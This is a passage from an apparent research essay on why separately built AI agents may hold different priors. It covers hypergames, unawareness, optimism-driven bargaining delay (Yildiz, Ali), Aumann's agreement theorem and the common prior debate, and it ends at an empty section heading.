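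Clifton's argument is the stronger one. Two companies with opposed interests may refuse to merge their agents and still want to avoid executed threats. In the threat game, they would only have to agree on how to estimate one number, and rough agreement would be enough unless their estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold. It is true that the agents don't know their partners, but that explanation doesn't identify the number.

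However, the principals would disagree about which prior to share. In the table, both sides get 0 with a shared credence of 0.05, while with a shared credence of 0.3 the Target loses 10 units and the Threatener gains 10. Both sides prefer either outcome to execution, but choosing between the two priors is itself a bargaining problem.

Shah also raised a more technical doubt. If A and B each have a complete set of beliefs about the other, then A must have beliefs about its own beliefs, which he thought was usually impossible. Michael Dennis replied that the standard theory avoids this problem by giving both agents beliefs over one set of possible worlds, where each world includes what the agents think. This works even if their priors differ, but the agents have to agree on what is possible, and separately built agents might not.

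### Hypergames

Clifton mentions in a footnote that agents might model their interaction as different games, and refers to the literature on hypergames, which P. G. Bennett began in 1977. A hypergame is a model of conflict in which each player has its own version of the game. In *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, Sasaki and Kijima (2012) define the simplest kind as a list of players with one complete game for each. A player's game consists of its beliefs about who is taking part, what each participant can do and how each ranks the outcomes. Each player also believes that its version is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, while only an outside analyst sees all the versions.

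In one of their examples, agent 1 thinks the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and agent 2 thinks it is Chicken. Each agent can be conciliatory or aggressive. In both versions, two conciliatory agents get 3 each, and an agent that is aggressive towards a conciliatory one gets 4. The versions differ about the rest:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma (agent 1's version) | Chicken (agent 2's version) |
|---|---|---|
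| Payoff from giving way to an aggressor | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff to each if both are aggressive | 2 | 1 |

In agent 1's version of the game, aggression is the best choice whatever the other agent does. In agent 2's version, it is better to give way to an aggressor, and in one equilibrium agent 2 is aggressive and agent 1 gives way. If agent 2 is aggressive in line with that equilibrium, agent 1 is aggressive too, and agent 2 gets what it considers the worst outcome.

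These two agents agree about who can do what, but in other cases an option is missing from one agent's model. Suppose A can make B a single offer for dividing 100 units, and A's principal has told it never to offer less than 20. In A's private model, B gets nothing if it refuses, so A offers 20. But B has another partner who would give it 30, so it refuses. A ends up with nothing and B with 30. A split of 65 for A and 35 for B would have been better for both.

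A's model does not include the possibility that B has another partner, so A has assigned it no probability at all, rather than a wrong one.

In a simple hypergame, B would also misread A. B assumes that its own version of the game is common knowledge, so it believes that A knew about the 30 units and chose to offer less. Sasaki and Kijima (2016), in *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, extend the analysis to agents that have views about each other's views. B could then realise that A didn't know about B's other partner and mention it, although A would have to decide whether to believe the claim.

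### Rewriting a missing option as a type

Harsanyi argued that a Bayesian game can represent a strategy a player cannot use as one that is available but has a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. Ignorance about what a player can do then becomes ignorance about its payoffs, which types can represent. In the example, B would always have the option of dealing with someone else, which would give 30 to the "connected" type of B and an enormous loss to the "isolated" type. A is certain that B is isolated.

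Sasaki and Kijima turn this into a general procedure for simple hypergames:

1. List every player and every action that appears in anyone's version of the game.
2. If an action is missing from a version, add it with a payoff of minus infinity for the player who would take it. If a version leaves out a whole player, add that player with "non-participation" as its only sensible action.
3. Give each player one type for each version of the game. Each type is certain that the other players have the same version as it does.

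They then prove that if each agent in the hypergame chooses an action that belongs to some Nash equilibrium of its own version of the game, the same actions appear in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the rewritten game, and that the reverse also holds.

But no common prior in the rewritten game can describe the real situation. A is certain that B shares its version of the game, so any prior over types that fits this certainty must give zero probability to the actual case, in which B's version is different. The procedure therefore restates the disagreement in terms of types without removing it.

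The case would be less extreme if A had given the connected type some positive probability *p*. An offer of 31 would satisfy both types and leave A with 69 units. An offer of 20 would leave A with 80 units if B was isolated and nothing if B was connected, for an average of 80(1 − *p*). A should therefore offer 31 if *p* is more than about 14 per cent. If A put the probability at 5 per cent, it would still offer 20 and B would sometimes refuse, but this would be an ordinary gamble under incomplete information.

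### Options an agent has not thought of

The rewriting treats A as if it had considered the possibility of another partner and dismissed it, but an agent may be unaware of that possibility. Sasaki and Kijima argue that this difference can be ignored in a single encounter if the aim is only to find the two kinds of hypergame equilibrium they study. The difference starts to matter when play continues.

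Suppose B openly takes the other deal, and A has to make another offer the next day. In the rewritten game, A has just seen something to which it gave zero probability. A cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because that would mean dividing by zero, and its model still implies that the other deal is terrible for B. An agent that had never thought of the other deal would instead learn that the deal exists and have to work out from scratch what it is worth to B. That agent may well decide that B did better by taking the deal, and raise its next offer. Sasaki and Kijima conclude that an analyst who cares about such changes has to ask whether the agent was aware of the option.

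Zero probability misrepresents unawareness in other ways too. An agent that gives an event zero probability must give its absence a probability of 1, whereas an agent unaware of the event has no view about either. *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* points out that models based on zero probability have to represent some unforeseen options as dominated, meaning that another option is always at least as good. But an unforeseen option may be the best one an agent has, as B's other deal was once A had offered 20.

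Game theorists have built models that represent unawareness directly. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, describe a situation as a set of games, which includes the analyst's game and every game that some player might believe is the true one. A strategy specifies what a player does in each game it might believe it is playing. The models also represent changes in awareness, since a player who uses a move may reveal to others that the move exists.

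The opening example is a missed opportunity for cooperation. A can stop the game, which gives each player 1, or pass the turn to B. A knows of only one reply B could make, which would leave A with 0, so A stops. B has a second reply that would have made both of them better off than stopping, but A doesn't know about it.

Halpern and Rêgo show that every game of this kind has an equilibrium. They construct a standard game, in which everyone is aware of every move, whose equilibria correspond one to one with those of the original. Standard mathematics therefore still applies to games with unawareness, but the types in the constructed game are the analyst's device, not possibilities the agents themselves have weighed.

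An agent that suspects its model is incomplete can partly protect itself. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual" move, which stands for something the other player might do that the agent cannot describe. The agent guesses the payoffs after such a move, much as a chess program estimates the value of a position without playing the game out. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country may be readier to make peace if it suspects its enemy has some unknown technology. In the bargaining example, A could add a virtual move for "B does something else" and guess that it is worth 30 to B. If A thought there was a 20 per cent chance that B had such a move, it would offer 31 and get a deal without knowing about the other partner.

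This depends on A suspecting that it is missing something. In an example from *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), one player knows about only two of her opponent's three moves and doesn't realize that she is missing one, so she has no reason to add a virtual move.

Agents can overlook their own options too. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), players can choose only among actions they are aware of. For example, if neither agent's model includes bets on a disputed estimate, neither can propose one, even when no fixed split would satisfy both.

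Experience does not always correct a faulty model. When B refuses an offer, A learns that something is wrong, but it may not be able to tell whether B has another partner, is bluffing or resents a low offer. A may learn nothing from an offer that B accepts. If A's principal had set the minimum at 35 units, B would have accepted, and A would have gone on believing that B had no alternative. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call a hypergame stable if its results give the players no reason to revise their views. The threat game can be stable in this sense too. A Target that gives in may never learn whether the Threatener was bluffing, and a Threatener that wrongly expects a refusal stays silent and never finds out that the Target would have paid.

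## When openly different beliefs delay agreement, and when they do not

The Threatener and the Target end in conflict because one of them is wrong about what the other believes. Agents can also disagree openly, when each knows the other's estimate and thinks it mistaken. If they face a single choice between a deal and conflict, the outcome depends on whether their optimism outweighs the losses from conflict. But most negotiators can refuse an offer and keep talking, so the outcome also depends on how long they expect to disagree. Two parties may reach a deal sooner if they expect the disagreement to last than if they expect events to resolve it soon.

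### A model of repeated offers

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) models two players who divide a pie of size 1. At each date, chance picks one of them to propose a split. If the other accepts, the game ends. If not, they try again at the next date, when the pie's value is multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Players who never agree get nothing.

In the earlier models by Stahl and Rubinstein, both players know how proposers are chosen, such as by strict alternation, and they settle at the first date. Yildiz's only change is to let the players hold different beliefs about who will propose and when. These beliefs matter because making offers is the only source of bargaining power in the model. Refusing an offer delays agreement and shrinks the pie, so the proposer can keep whatever the delay would have destroyed. In a real negotiation, the same advantage might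 come from a mediator's support or a change in the market.

Let *p*₁ₜ be the probability that player 1 assigns to being the proposer at date *t*, and *p*₂ₜ the probability that player 2 assigns to being the proposer. Optimism about that date is, as before, the excess of their sum over 1:

*y*ₜ = *p*₁ₜ + *p*₂ₜ − 1

It is 0 if the players agree on the odds and 1 if each is certain it will propose. Here the forecasts are about future bargaining power, not who would win a conflict.

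### Why a longer game can bring an earlier deal

Suppose δ is 0.7, there are only two dates, and each player is certain that it will propose at the second. The proposer at the second date can take the whole pie, because the other player would get nothing by refusing. Each player therefore expects to get the whole pie at the second date, which is worth 0.7 at the first. A deal at the first date would have to give each of them at least 0.7, but there is only 1 to divide, so they wait and lose 30 per cent of the pie's value.

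Suppose there is a third date, and each player is certain that it will make all the remaining offers. By the same reasoning, the players would fail to agree at the second date. Both foresee this, so they know that refusing today means waiting two dates. Each expects to get the whole pie then, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 today, so each would accept no less than 0.49 now. These shares add up to 0.98, which is less than the whole pie, so the players settle at once, with 0.51 for the proposer and 0.49 for the other player.

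Adding more dates does not bring the delay back:

| Number of dates | What each player expects from waiting at the first date | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | Deal at the second date |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Immediate deal |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.71 | Immediate deal |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Immediate deal |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.77 | Immediate deal |

With four dates, each player is certain that it will propose at the second date. But the other player's own optimism will lead it to reject anything below 0.49 at that date, so the proposer can keep only 0.51, which is worth about 0.36 today.

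To put this generally, let *S*ₜ be the sum of what the two players expect at the start of date *t*, each using its own beliefs. They can agree at date *t* only if δ*S*ₜ₊₁ is at most 1. When they can,

*S*ₜ = 1 + *y*ₜ(1 − δ*S*ₜ₊₁)

The bracket is the proposer's advantage. If the players expect a lot from the next date, the bracket is small, so optimism, which multiplies it, has little effect. Suppose *S*ₜ₊₁ is at least 1 but low enough for a deal at date *t*. Then *S*ₜ lies between 1 and 2 − δ. So δ*S*ₜ is at most δ(2 − δ) = 1 − (1 − δ)², which is never more than 1, and the players can also agree one date earlier. The same argument applies to each earlier date, back to the start of the game.

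This is the core of Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem. It makes the following assumptions:

- The players are risk-neutral, share the discount factor δ, can divide the pie in any proportion and get nothing without an agreement.
- The rules and both players' beliefs are common knowledge.
- Each player thinks the choice of proposer at one date is independent of the choice at any other, so it learns nothing about future proposers from past ones.
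- Optimism *y*ₜ is zero or more at every date up to some date *T*.

Under these conditions, the players would agree at any date before *T* − *L* − 1, where *L* is the whole number for which 1 < 2δᴸ ≤ 1/δ. If the game has no last date and optimism never falls below zero, they agree at the first date.

*L* is the longest possible run of dates without a deal, roughly the number of dates the pie takes to lose half its value. It is 1 when δ is 0.7 and 68 when δ is 0.99. The optimism must therefore last long enough that waiting for it to end would shrink the pie substantially.

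A second theorem shows that a sharp fall in optimism causes the delay in the two-date game. Still assuming independence, Yildiz proves that players also agree immediately if, for long enough, optimism never falls by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one date to the next. A deadline causes a larger fall because, once it has passed, neither player expects to make any more offers, which has the same effect as *y*ₜ = −1. In the two-date game, optimism drops from 1 to −1 after the last date.

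### Waiting for a deadline

When a firm deadline is near, optimistic players may wait for it. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, shows that they settle only at the last possible date if *D*(1 + *y*) is greater than 1, where *D* is the share of the pie's value left by then and *y* is their optimism about who will propose. If each is certain of making the last offer, they will wait even if they lose almost half the pie's value by doing so. If each puts its chance at 65 per cent, they will wait if the loss is below about 23 per cent.

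Making the deadline uncertain can remove this effect. Yildiz gives the example of a market that might close at any time between 4:50 and 5:10 instead of at exactly 5:00. If the players can make offers very frequently, and their optimism either stays at or above zero or changes smoothly, they settle almost at once. A proposer has great power only when talks are very likely to end within moments, and a player that waits for such a moment will probably find that talks have already ended.

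The result assumes that bargaining power can shift as quickly as the players exchange offers, which Yildiz considers unrealistic. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) studies bargaining power that changes only with important events such as elections. Optimistic parties delay agreement if they expect bargaining power to become more durable, so an approaching election or deadline can cause gridlock.

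### Waiting to persuade

Optimism can also fall because the players learn. A player that believes its position is strong must expect future events to show this. If the second player is open to evidence, the first may find it worthwhile to wait for that evidence to change the second player's mind. The second player expects the evidence to change the first player's mind instead, so both wait.

Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, keeps the model of repeated offers with no final date, but lets the players learn from who gets to propose. Suppose δ is 0.99 and each player starts out as if it had already watched ten dates and had been the proposer at eight of them, so each puts its own chance of proposing at 80 per cent and optimism is 0.6. Both then see who proposes at each date and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After *t* dates, optimism is 6/(10 + *t*), regardless of who proposed.

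With these numbers, the players settle at date 11, counting the first date as 0, and lose about 10 per cent of the pie. At the start, each expects about 0.56 from waiting, so no split can satisfy both.

The players settle at date 11, while their beliefs still differ, because they are now learning so slowly that it is no longer worth waiting for the other to change its mind. Optimism is still about 0.29 at that date. Yildiz calls optimism negligible once it could not cause a delay under any pattern of beliefs, and in this example that takes until date 584.

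Firmer beliefs can therefore lead to an earlier deal. If each player started out as if it had watched 100 dates and proposed at 80 of them, optimism would still begin at 0.6, but the players would settle at once because neither would expect to persuade the other soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

This delay differs from delay caused by private information, which in the usual models is only a possibility because some types settle at once. Here both players know the settlement date from the start, but not the terms, which depend on who gets to propose before then. Both also know that some immediate split would be better for each of them than waiting, but they cannot agree on which one because they forecast the events that will set the later terms differently.

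More patient players wait longer, and Yildiz shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Their losses do not grow in the same way, because patient players lose a smaller share of the pie with each date they wait. In his review of this research, Yildiz reports that players can lose about 17 per cent of the pie by waiting to persuade each other, compared with about half by waiting until a deadline.

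### More than two parties

With three or more parties, lasting optimism no longer guarantees an immediate deal. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extends the model to *n* players who must all accept an offer. Optimism is again the sum of the probabilities that players assign to their own chances of proposing, minus 1, but can now reach *n* − 1. Beliefs stay fixed, so players don't delay in order to persuade each other.

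In Ali's example, three players have five dates, numbered 0 to 4, and a discount factor of 0.57. Each is certain that it will always propose. Working backwards:

- At date 4, the proposer takes everything.
- At date 3, each player expects 0.57 from waiting, so there is no deal.
- At date 2, each expects about 0.32, so a deal is possible and the proposer keeps about 0.35.
- At date 1, each expects only about 0.20, and the proposer keeps about 0.60.
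- At date 0, each expects about 0.34 from waiting. Together they need slightly more than the whole pie, so there is no deal.

They settle at date 1, after losing 43 per cent of the pie. The proposer at date 1 can get a deal by offering little, which makes proposing then so valuable that it prevents a deal at date 0.

With fixed optimism *y*, Ali finds that every sufficiently long game with a deadline ends in immediate agreement if δ*y* is at most 1. If δ*y* is greater than 1, then for almost all parameter values some arbitrarily long games begin with a delay. As the game is extended, dates when a deal is possible keep alternating with stalemates. With two players, δ*y* is always below 1, because *y* is at most 1 and δ is below 1. With three players and a discount factor of 0.9, δ*y* exceeds 1 if each player puts its own chance of proposing above about 70 per cent, more than twice the one-third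 each would have if all were equally likely to propose.

The losses can be large when offers are far apart. In one of Ali's simulations, ten players who are each certain of proposing, with a discount factor of 0.7, wait two dates and lose 51 per cent of the pie. When offers are frequent, the loss in long games shrinks towards zero, though there may still be some delay. The voting rule also matters. If a proposal needs only a majority, players accept less because they fear being left out of a later deal, and the threshold for δ*y* rises from 1 to about 2. For three players with equal chances, the threshold is exactly 2, and their δ*y* can never exceed it.

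If the game has no last date, the theory allows both immediate agreement and delay for very optimistic players. They agree at once in the equilibrium where they behave the same way at every date. Ali also constructs an equilibrium with delay in which their behavior depends only on whether the date is odd or even.

### Evidence and trial dates in a lawsuit

A lawsuit combines a deadline with the chance of new evidence. In the model by Vasserman and Yildiz, optimism is again the gap between the two sides' forecasts of a verdict against the defendant. Every day of negotiation costs both sides money. At any time before the trial, one decisive piece of evidence may reveal what the verdict would be, in which case the two sides settle immediately.

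In the earlier lawsuit, with a judgment of $100,000 and trial costs of $10,000 for each side, settlement was impossible if the gap between the two sides' probabilities of liability exceeded 20 percentage points. Suppose that negotiation also costs each side $100 a day, that the decisive evidence has a 2 per cent chance of appearing each day, and that the two sides are equally likely to make the next offer. Waiting for the evidence then costs the two sides together an average of $200/0.02 = $10,000. If the evidence shows that the defendant is liable, they will settle for $100,000. Before the trial date, they therefore wait if the gap multiplied by $100,000 is more than $10,000, which means a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

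| Gap between the two forecasts | What happens if no evidence appears |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | Immediate settlement |
| More than 10 and up to 20 points | Settlement on the trial date |
| More than 20 points | Trial |

In the middle row, the parties' disagreement is small enough to avoid a trial, but they still pay for the whole period of negotiation because each hopes that the evidence will appear and prove it right.

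The pattern changes if one side has more bargaining power. Vasserman and Yildiz call the plaintiff powerful if its share of the savings from an early settlement is larger than its share of the daily costs. A powerful plaintiff can get more from a defendant who is proved liable early, because there are more future costs to save, so waiting for evidence is most attractive at the beginning. If the trial is far enough away, even parties who are only slightly optimistic will wait until a fixed period before it. If the defendant is powerful, the incentive to wait is weakest when the trial is far off, so the parties settle immediately if the trial date is distant enough.

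The model predicts that many cases settle at the beginning or on the trial date, with settlements becoming less frequent in between. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of civil cases in Arizona in which 70 per cent settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13 per cent on the day itself. This fits the model, but they note that some models of private information produce a similar pattern, so the timing alone cannot show that optimism is the cause. The model also predicts that cases still open become more likely to settle as time passes, but studies disagree on whether this happens.

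### Conditions that AI agents might not meet

The immediate agreement theorem would be reassuring for two AI agents with different priors, but they could easily violate its assumptions.

Each agent would have to know the other's beliefs. Asking might not be enough, because in Yildiz's model a player gets more when the other knows it is optimistic, so agents have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. An example that Yildiz credits to Eddie Dekel shows how delay returns when beliefs are hidden. Player 1 is certain that it will make every later offer. Player 2 probably shares this belief, but it may be a confident type that is certain it will propose tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.7, the confident type expects to give 0.7 to player 1 tomorrow and keep 0.3, which is worth 0.21 today. Player 1 could offer 0.21 and be sure of a deal. But if it is more than 79 per cent sure that player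 2 is not the confident type, it does better by offering nothing, which a confident player 2 refuses.

The negotiation may also be too short. Exchanging offers faster does not solve this, because the length needed depends on how long the pie takes to lose half its value. If the pie loses 1 per cent of its value each day, this takes about 69 days, whether the agents exchange one offer a day or a thousand. A principal that tells its agent to close a deal by Friday could therefore cause the agents to wait until Friday.

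Faster offers also make the theorem more demanding because the agents must reason backwards through more dates. According to Yildiz, if players can count on each other's rationality only for the next *k* dates, and only to *k* levels of "each is certain that the other is certain", their payoffs are fixed only to within δᵏ. For *k* = 10, that is about 0.03 of the pie if δ is 0.7, but 0.90 if δ is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing.

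Many agents will also have an outside option, something they can do without the other's consent, such as going to court or starting a conflict. Suppose δ is 0.7 and each player is certain that it can walk away tomorrow with 0.8 while the other would get nothing. Each values this option at 0.56 today, so they cannot agree, and Yildiz shows that a longer game would not help. The other's optimism limits what a player can expect from a later deal, but not what it expects from leaving. This is why more rounds of talks would not help the agents that each expect 60 of the 100 units from conflict.

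Some disagreements about a breakdown cause no delay. Yildiz finds that if a breakdown would leave both players with nothing, they settle at once, however much they disagree about its probability. When only one player is optimistic about its outside option, a long enough game also ends at the first date, but that player may leave instead of agreeing.

Finally, the model lets a player whose offer is refused make a different one later. Agents that commit to incompatible demands before talks begin can't revise them after a refusal.

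## Why separately built agents need not share a prior

In the models of delay, two players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Many game theorists doubt that rational players could do this. Their view rests on the common prior assumption, which says that rational people hold different beliefs only because they have learned different things. If so, a disagreement should not last once both players know about it.

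### The Harsanyi doctrine

Harsanyi used a single prior to make his games solvable, but he also defended it as a principle of rationality, which game theorists call the Harsanyi doctrine. As Aumann (1976) summarizes it in *Agreeing to Disagree*, people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

One of Aumann's examples shows the doctrine at its most plausible. Two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One tosses the coin and sees heads, and the other tosses it and sees tails. The first gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads, while the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these probabilities, both move to 1/2.

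Now suppose both have watched the same two tosses, one heads and one tails, but one of them started out as confident in heads as someone who had already seen eight heads and two tails. That person still puts the chance of heads at about 71 per cent and the other puts it at 50 per cent, though neither has any evidence the other lacks. A defender of the doctrine would say that the extra confidence is a mistake unless it came from real tosses, in which case the other person should hear about them.

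In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) explicitly assumes a common prior and allows "information" to include a person's experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. This broad definition makes the assumption easier to accept, since almost any difference between two people then counts as information, but harder to use, because nobody can report a whole upbringing to a negotiating partner. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an upbringing would be its entire training.

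Aumann's main theorem in the 1987 paper depends on the assumption of a common prior. If players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that they all maximise their expected payoffs, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. They act as if a mediator had drawn a combination of actions at random and told each player only its own action, and no player could expect to gain by choosing a different one.

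In Aumann's version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both give way. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the aggressive player gets 7. If both are aggressive, they fight and get nothing. Compared with giving way, aggression therefore gains 1 if the other player gives way and loses 2 if it is aggressive, so a player chooses aggression only when it thinks the other is at least twice as likely to give way as to be aggressive. Under a shared prior, each of the two outcomes in which only one player is aggressive must be at least twice as likely as a fight, which limits the probability of a fight to one in five. Without a shared prior, each player can be nearly certain that the other will give way. They can then fight every time, even though it is common knowledge that both are maximising their expected payoffs.

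### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved the best-known consequence of a common prior in his 1976 paper: people who share a prior "cannot agree to disagree". Suppose two people have the same prior, each receives some private information, and they then assign probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ to an event *E*. If both probabilities are common knowledge, then *q*₁ = *q*₂.

The proof is short. Each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups, and the person learns only which group contains the true state. Let *C* be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and never splits a group of either person. Whatever is common knowledge must hold in every state in *C*. So if *q*₁ is common knowledge, the first person assigns *q*₁ to *E* in every one of their groups inside *C*. Adding up these groups, with *P* as the shared prior, gives

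*P*(*E* and *C*) = *q*₁*P*(*C*)

The same steps for the second person give *P*(*E* and *C*) = *q*₂*P*(*C*), so *q*₁ and *q*₂ must be equal. If the two people had different priors, the equations would involve different quantities and the argument would fail.

Two agents with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, in which *E* is true in states 1 and 4. Person 1 learns only whether the state is among the first two. Person 2 learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, person 1 gives *E* a probability of 1/2 and person 2 gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but the figures are not common knowledge, because person 2 cannot rule out state 3, where person 1 would not know whether person 2's figure was 1/3 or 1. If person 2 announced 1/3 and person 1 then announced 1/2, person 2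 could rule out state 3 and would also move to 1/2.

The theorem also assumes that the two people believe each other's announcements, which bargainers have reason not to do. It requires more than a shared prior, too. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Harvey Lederman points out that the usual defence of the doctrine supports only the claim that rational agents update on a common prior, not that they know what it is. In the threat game, a Threatener whose prior matches the Target's may still misjudge the Target's credence if it does not know that the priors match.

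Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi's view. He did not consider this evidence conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias in reasoning.

### Hanson's argument about origins

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors in a different way, by considering what agents must believe about where their priors came from. In a standard model, agents cannot ask this question, because everyone's prior is fixed and known from the start. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which an agent does not yet know which priors it and the others will receive. He calls its beliefs at this stage its pre-prior, written *q*. His pre-rationality condition is that an agent's actual prior should match its pre-prior once it takes into account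 who received which prior. For agents A and B, with priors *p*_A and *p*_B, A's condition is

*q*_A(*E* | *p*_A, *p*_B) = *p*_A(*E*)

Suppose A's prior gives *E* a probability of 0.7 and B's gives it 0.4. The condition then requires A's pre-prior to give *E* a probability of 0.7 conditional on the actual priors, and 0.4 conditional on the two priors being swapped. So A must believe that *E* would have been less likely if the priors had been swapped. This means A must think that the process that produced its own prior responded to the truth about *E*, and that B's prior adds no further information. B must likewise think that the process behind its own prior responded to the truth about *E*, and that A's prior adds nothing.

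Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. If they think their different leanings came from genes, they have trouble justifying the disagreement, because inheritance works the same way for both of them and doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

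Hanson's condition is a serious challenge to some disagreements between AI agents. Developers set a network's weights at random before training. If those random weights were the only reason two agents disagreed about whether a counterpart could commit to a threat, neither agent could defend its own estimate under the condition.

Agents from different companies could more easily be exceptions to the argument. Each might believe that its own developer's methods produce more accurate priors, which Hanson's condition permits because it does not require common pre-priors. An agent also has to use some prior to judge where its prior came from, so two agents may assess the same training methods differently. Besides, Hanson's condition is a standard for rational agents, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that a network meets it.

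### Objections to the assumption

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, on which most economists rely, both come from a single person's choices. The theory does not require two people to like the same food or give the same odds. An agent also has its prior before it sees the evidence that would reveal how accurate the prior is. This answers one possible defense of common priors, that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be more or less accurate.

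Economists also have a practical reason to assume common priors. Hellman notes in *Almost Common Priors* that some fear that a theorist who could choose each player's prior freely could explain almost any outcome. That may be a good reason to restrict an economic model, but it does not make two real agents more likely to share a prior.

A more basic objection is that the common prior assumption may have no clear meaning. Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considers two readings of Aumann's model. In the first, the model only represents what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other. The "prior stage" is then a mathematical device that no player went through, and Gul argues that an assumption about it cannot be interpreted. In the second, the players really held the prior before they learned anything. Gul considers this reading un-Bayesian and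 adds that it creates problems for the common prior assumption and for the idea that players assign probabilities to their own actions.

Aumann replied in the same year. In a sentence that Lederman quotes, he says the common prior assumption expresses the idea that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. On this view, the assumption is a standard for judging people's current beliefs, so the prior stage need not have happened. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence purely formal and finds it hard to give the assumption any real content.

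Gul's objection applies differently to AI agents, because some of them have a real prior stage. If a company deploys two copies of one trained model, they start in the same state and then receive different instructions and evidence, so it is natural to describe them as having a common prior. Two models trained by different companies never had a shared starting point, so assuming a common prior for them means assuming that two separate training processes produced the same prior.

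### The betting test

A common prior can be defined without any earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) state the assumption entirely in terms of people's present beliefs. It can also be stated in terms of bets. When the number of states is finite, two agents have a common prior if and only if there is no bet between them from which, in every possible state, both expect to profit. Hellman credits this result to Morris, among others.

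Suppose A gives an event a probability of 0.7 and B gives it 0.4, whatever either of them has privately learned. B sells A a ticket for 0.55 units that pays 1 unit if the event happens. A expects to gain 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15, and B expects to gain 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. Both want the bet whatever they have learned, so they have no common prior.

If two agents share a prior, no bet between them can give both a positive expected gain in every state. Whatever one wins, the other loses, so their expected gains, averaged over all states with that prior, add up to zero.

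The words "in every possible state" are essential. The two people who each tossed the coin once would both like to trade a ticket on heads at 0.5, since one thinks it is worth 2/3 and the other 1/3. But the buyer would not have wanted it after seeing tails. They share a prior, and the bet looks good to both only because of what they happened to see. (Each should also be suspicious of the other's eagerness to trade, for the reasons Fey and Ramsay give in their dice game.)

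The test also shows that agents with different priors can end up with beliefs that a shared prior would have produced. In an example of Hellman's with eight states, player 1 initially thinks that states 7 and 8 are each one and a half times as likely as any other. Player 2 thinks that each of the last four is three times as likely as each of the first four. Player 1 then learns whether the true state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and player 2 learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each player now treats the states within the group they have learned as equally likely, as they would if both had started with equal odds on all eight, so no bet will look good to both in every state. Separate development is therefore a reason to expect different priors, but it does not prove that the difference will still matter once the agents have received their information.

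Even simple beliefs can rule out a common prior. Suppose agents A and B can each be strong or weak. A strong A thinks B is strong with probability 2/3, and a weak A puts this at 1/3. B thinks A is strong with probability 1/2, whichever type B is. No common prior can produce these beliefs, because the two agents' strengths would have to be correlated to fit A's beliefs and independent to fit B's.

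*Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) reports a general result from joint work with Dov Samet. With finitely many states, either every set of beliefs has a common prior or almost none does, depending only on how the agents' information divides up the states. With two types for each agent, as here, almost no sets of beliefs fit a common prior, and a tiny change to one that does is usually enough to make it stop fitting.

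An outside observer can find it hard to show that agents lack a common prior. Lipman (2003) proves that, in finite models, a common prior restricts any finite number of levels of belief only by requiring agents to agree on what is possible. Suppose a developer asks two agents for their credences, then for their estimates of each other's credences, and so on. If neither agent rules out anything the other considers possible, some model with a common prior fits all their answers, however many rounds of questions the developer asks.

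### How far from a common prior

Since an exact common prior is so fragile, it is more useful to know how far two agents are from having one. Hellman's measure compares all the priors that would fit A's present beliefs with all those that would fit B's, and finds the closest pair. For two agents, the prior distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that this pair gives to each state. If A's prior in the pair gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and B's gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the differences add up to 0.6 and δ is 0.3.

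The distance is zero exactly when the agents have a common prior. If their credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences can differ by at most δ. The distance also limits how much both agents can expect to gain from a bet. On a ticket that pays 1 unit, two agents with a distance of 0.3 cannot both be sure of an expected gain above 0.15, the gain each expected at the price of 0.55.

When A and B bargain, their optimism is the gap between their credences that A will win, so when their estimates are common knowledge, optimism cannot exceed δ. If δ is no more than the combined costs of conflict divided by the stakes, both will always accept at least one split. For fixed costs, higher stakes lower this threshold, so a δ that once guaranteed an acceptable split may no longer do so. Hellman similarly notes that if δ is below one in a billion, two players may have to bet billions of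 dollars before both can expect to gain more than a few pennies.

When the stakes are modest, a small distance therefore keeps open disagreements from making a deal impossible. It does not prevent clashing Nash demands, which any optimism will produce. It also does not help when an agent is wrong about what the other believes, because the bound applies only to beliefs that are common knowledge.

### Why AI agents may start from different priors

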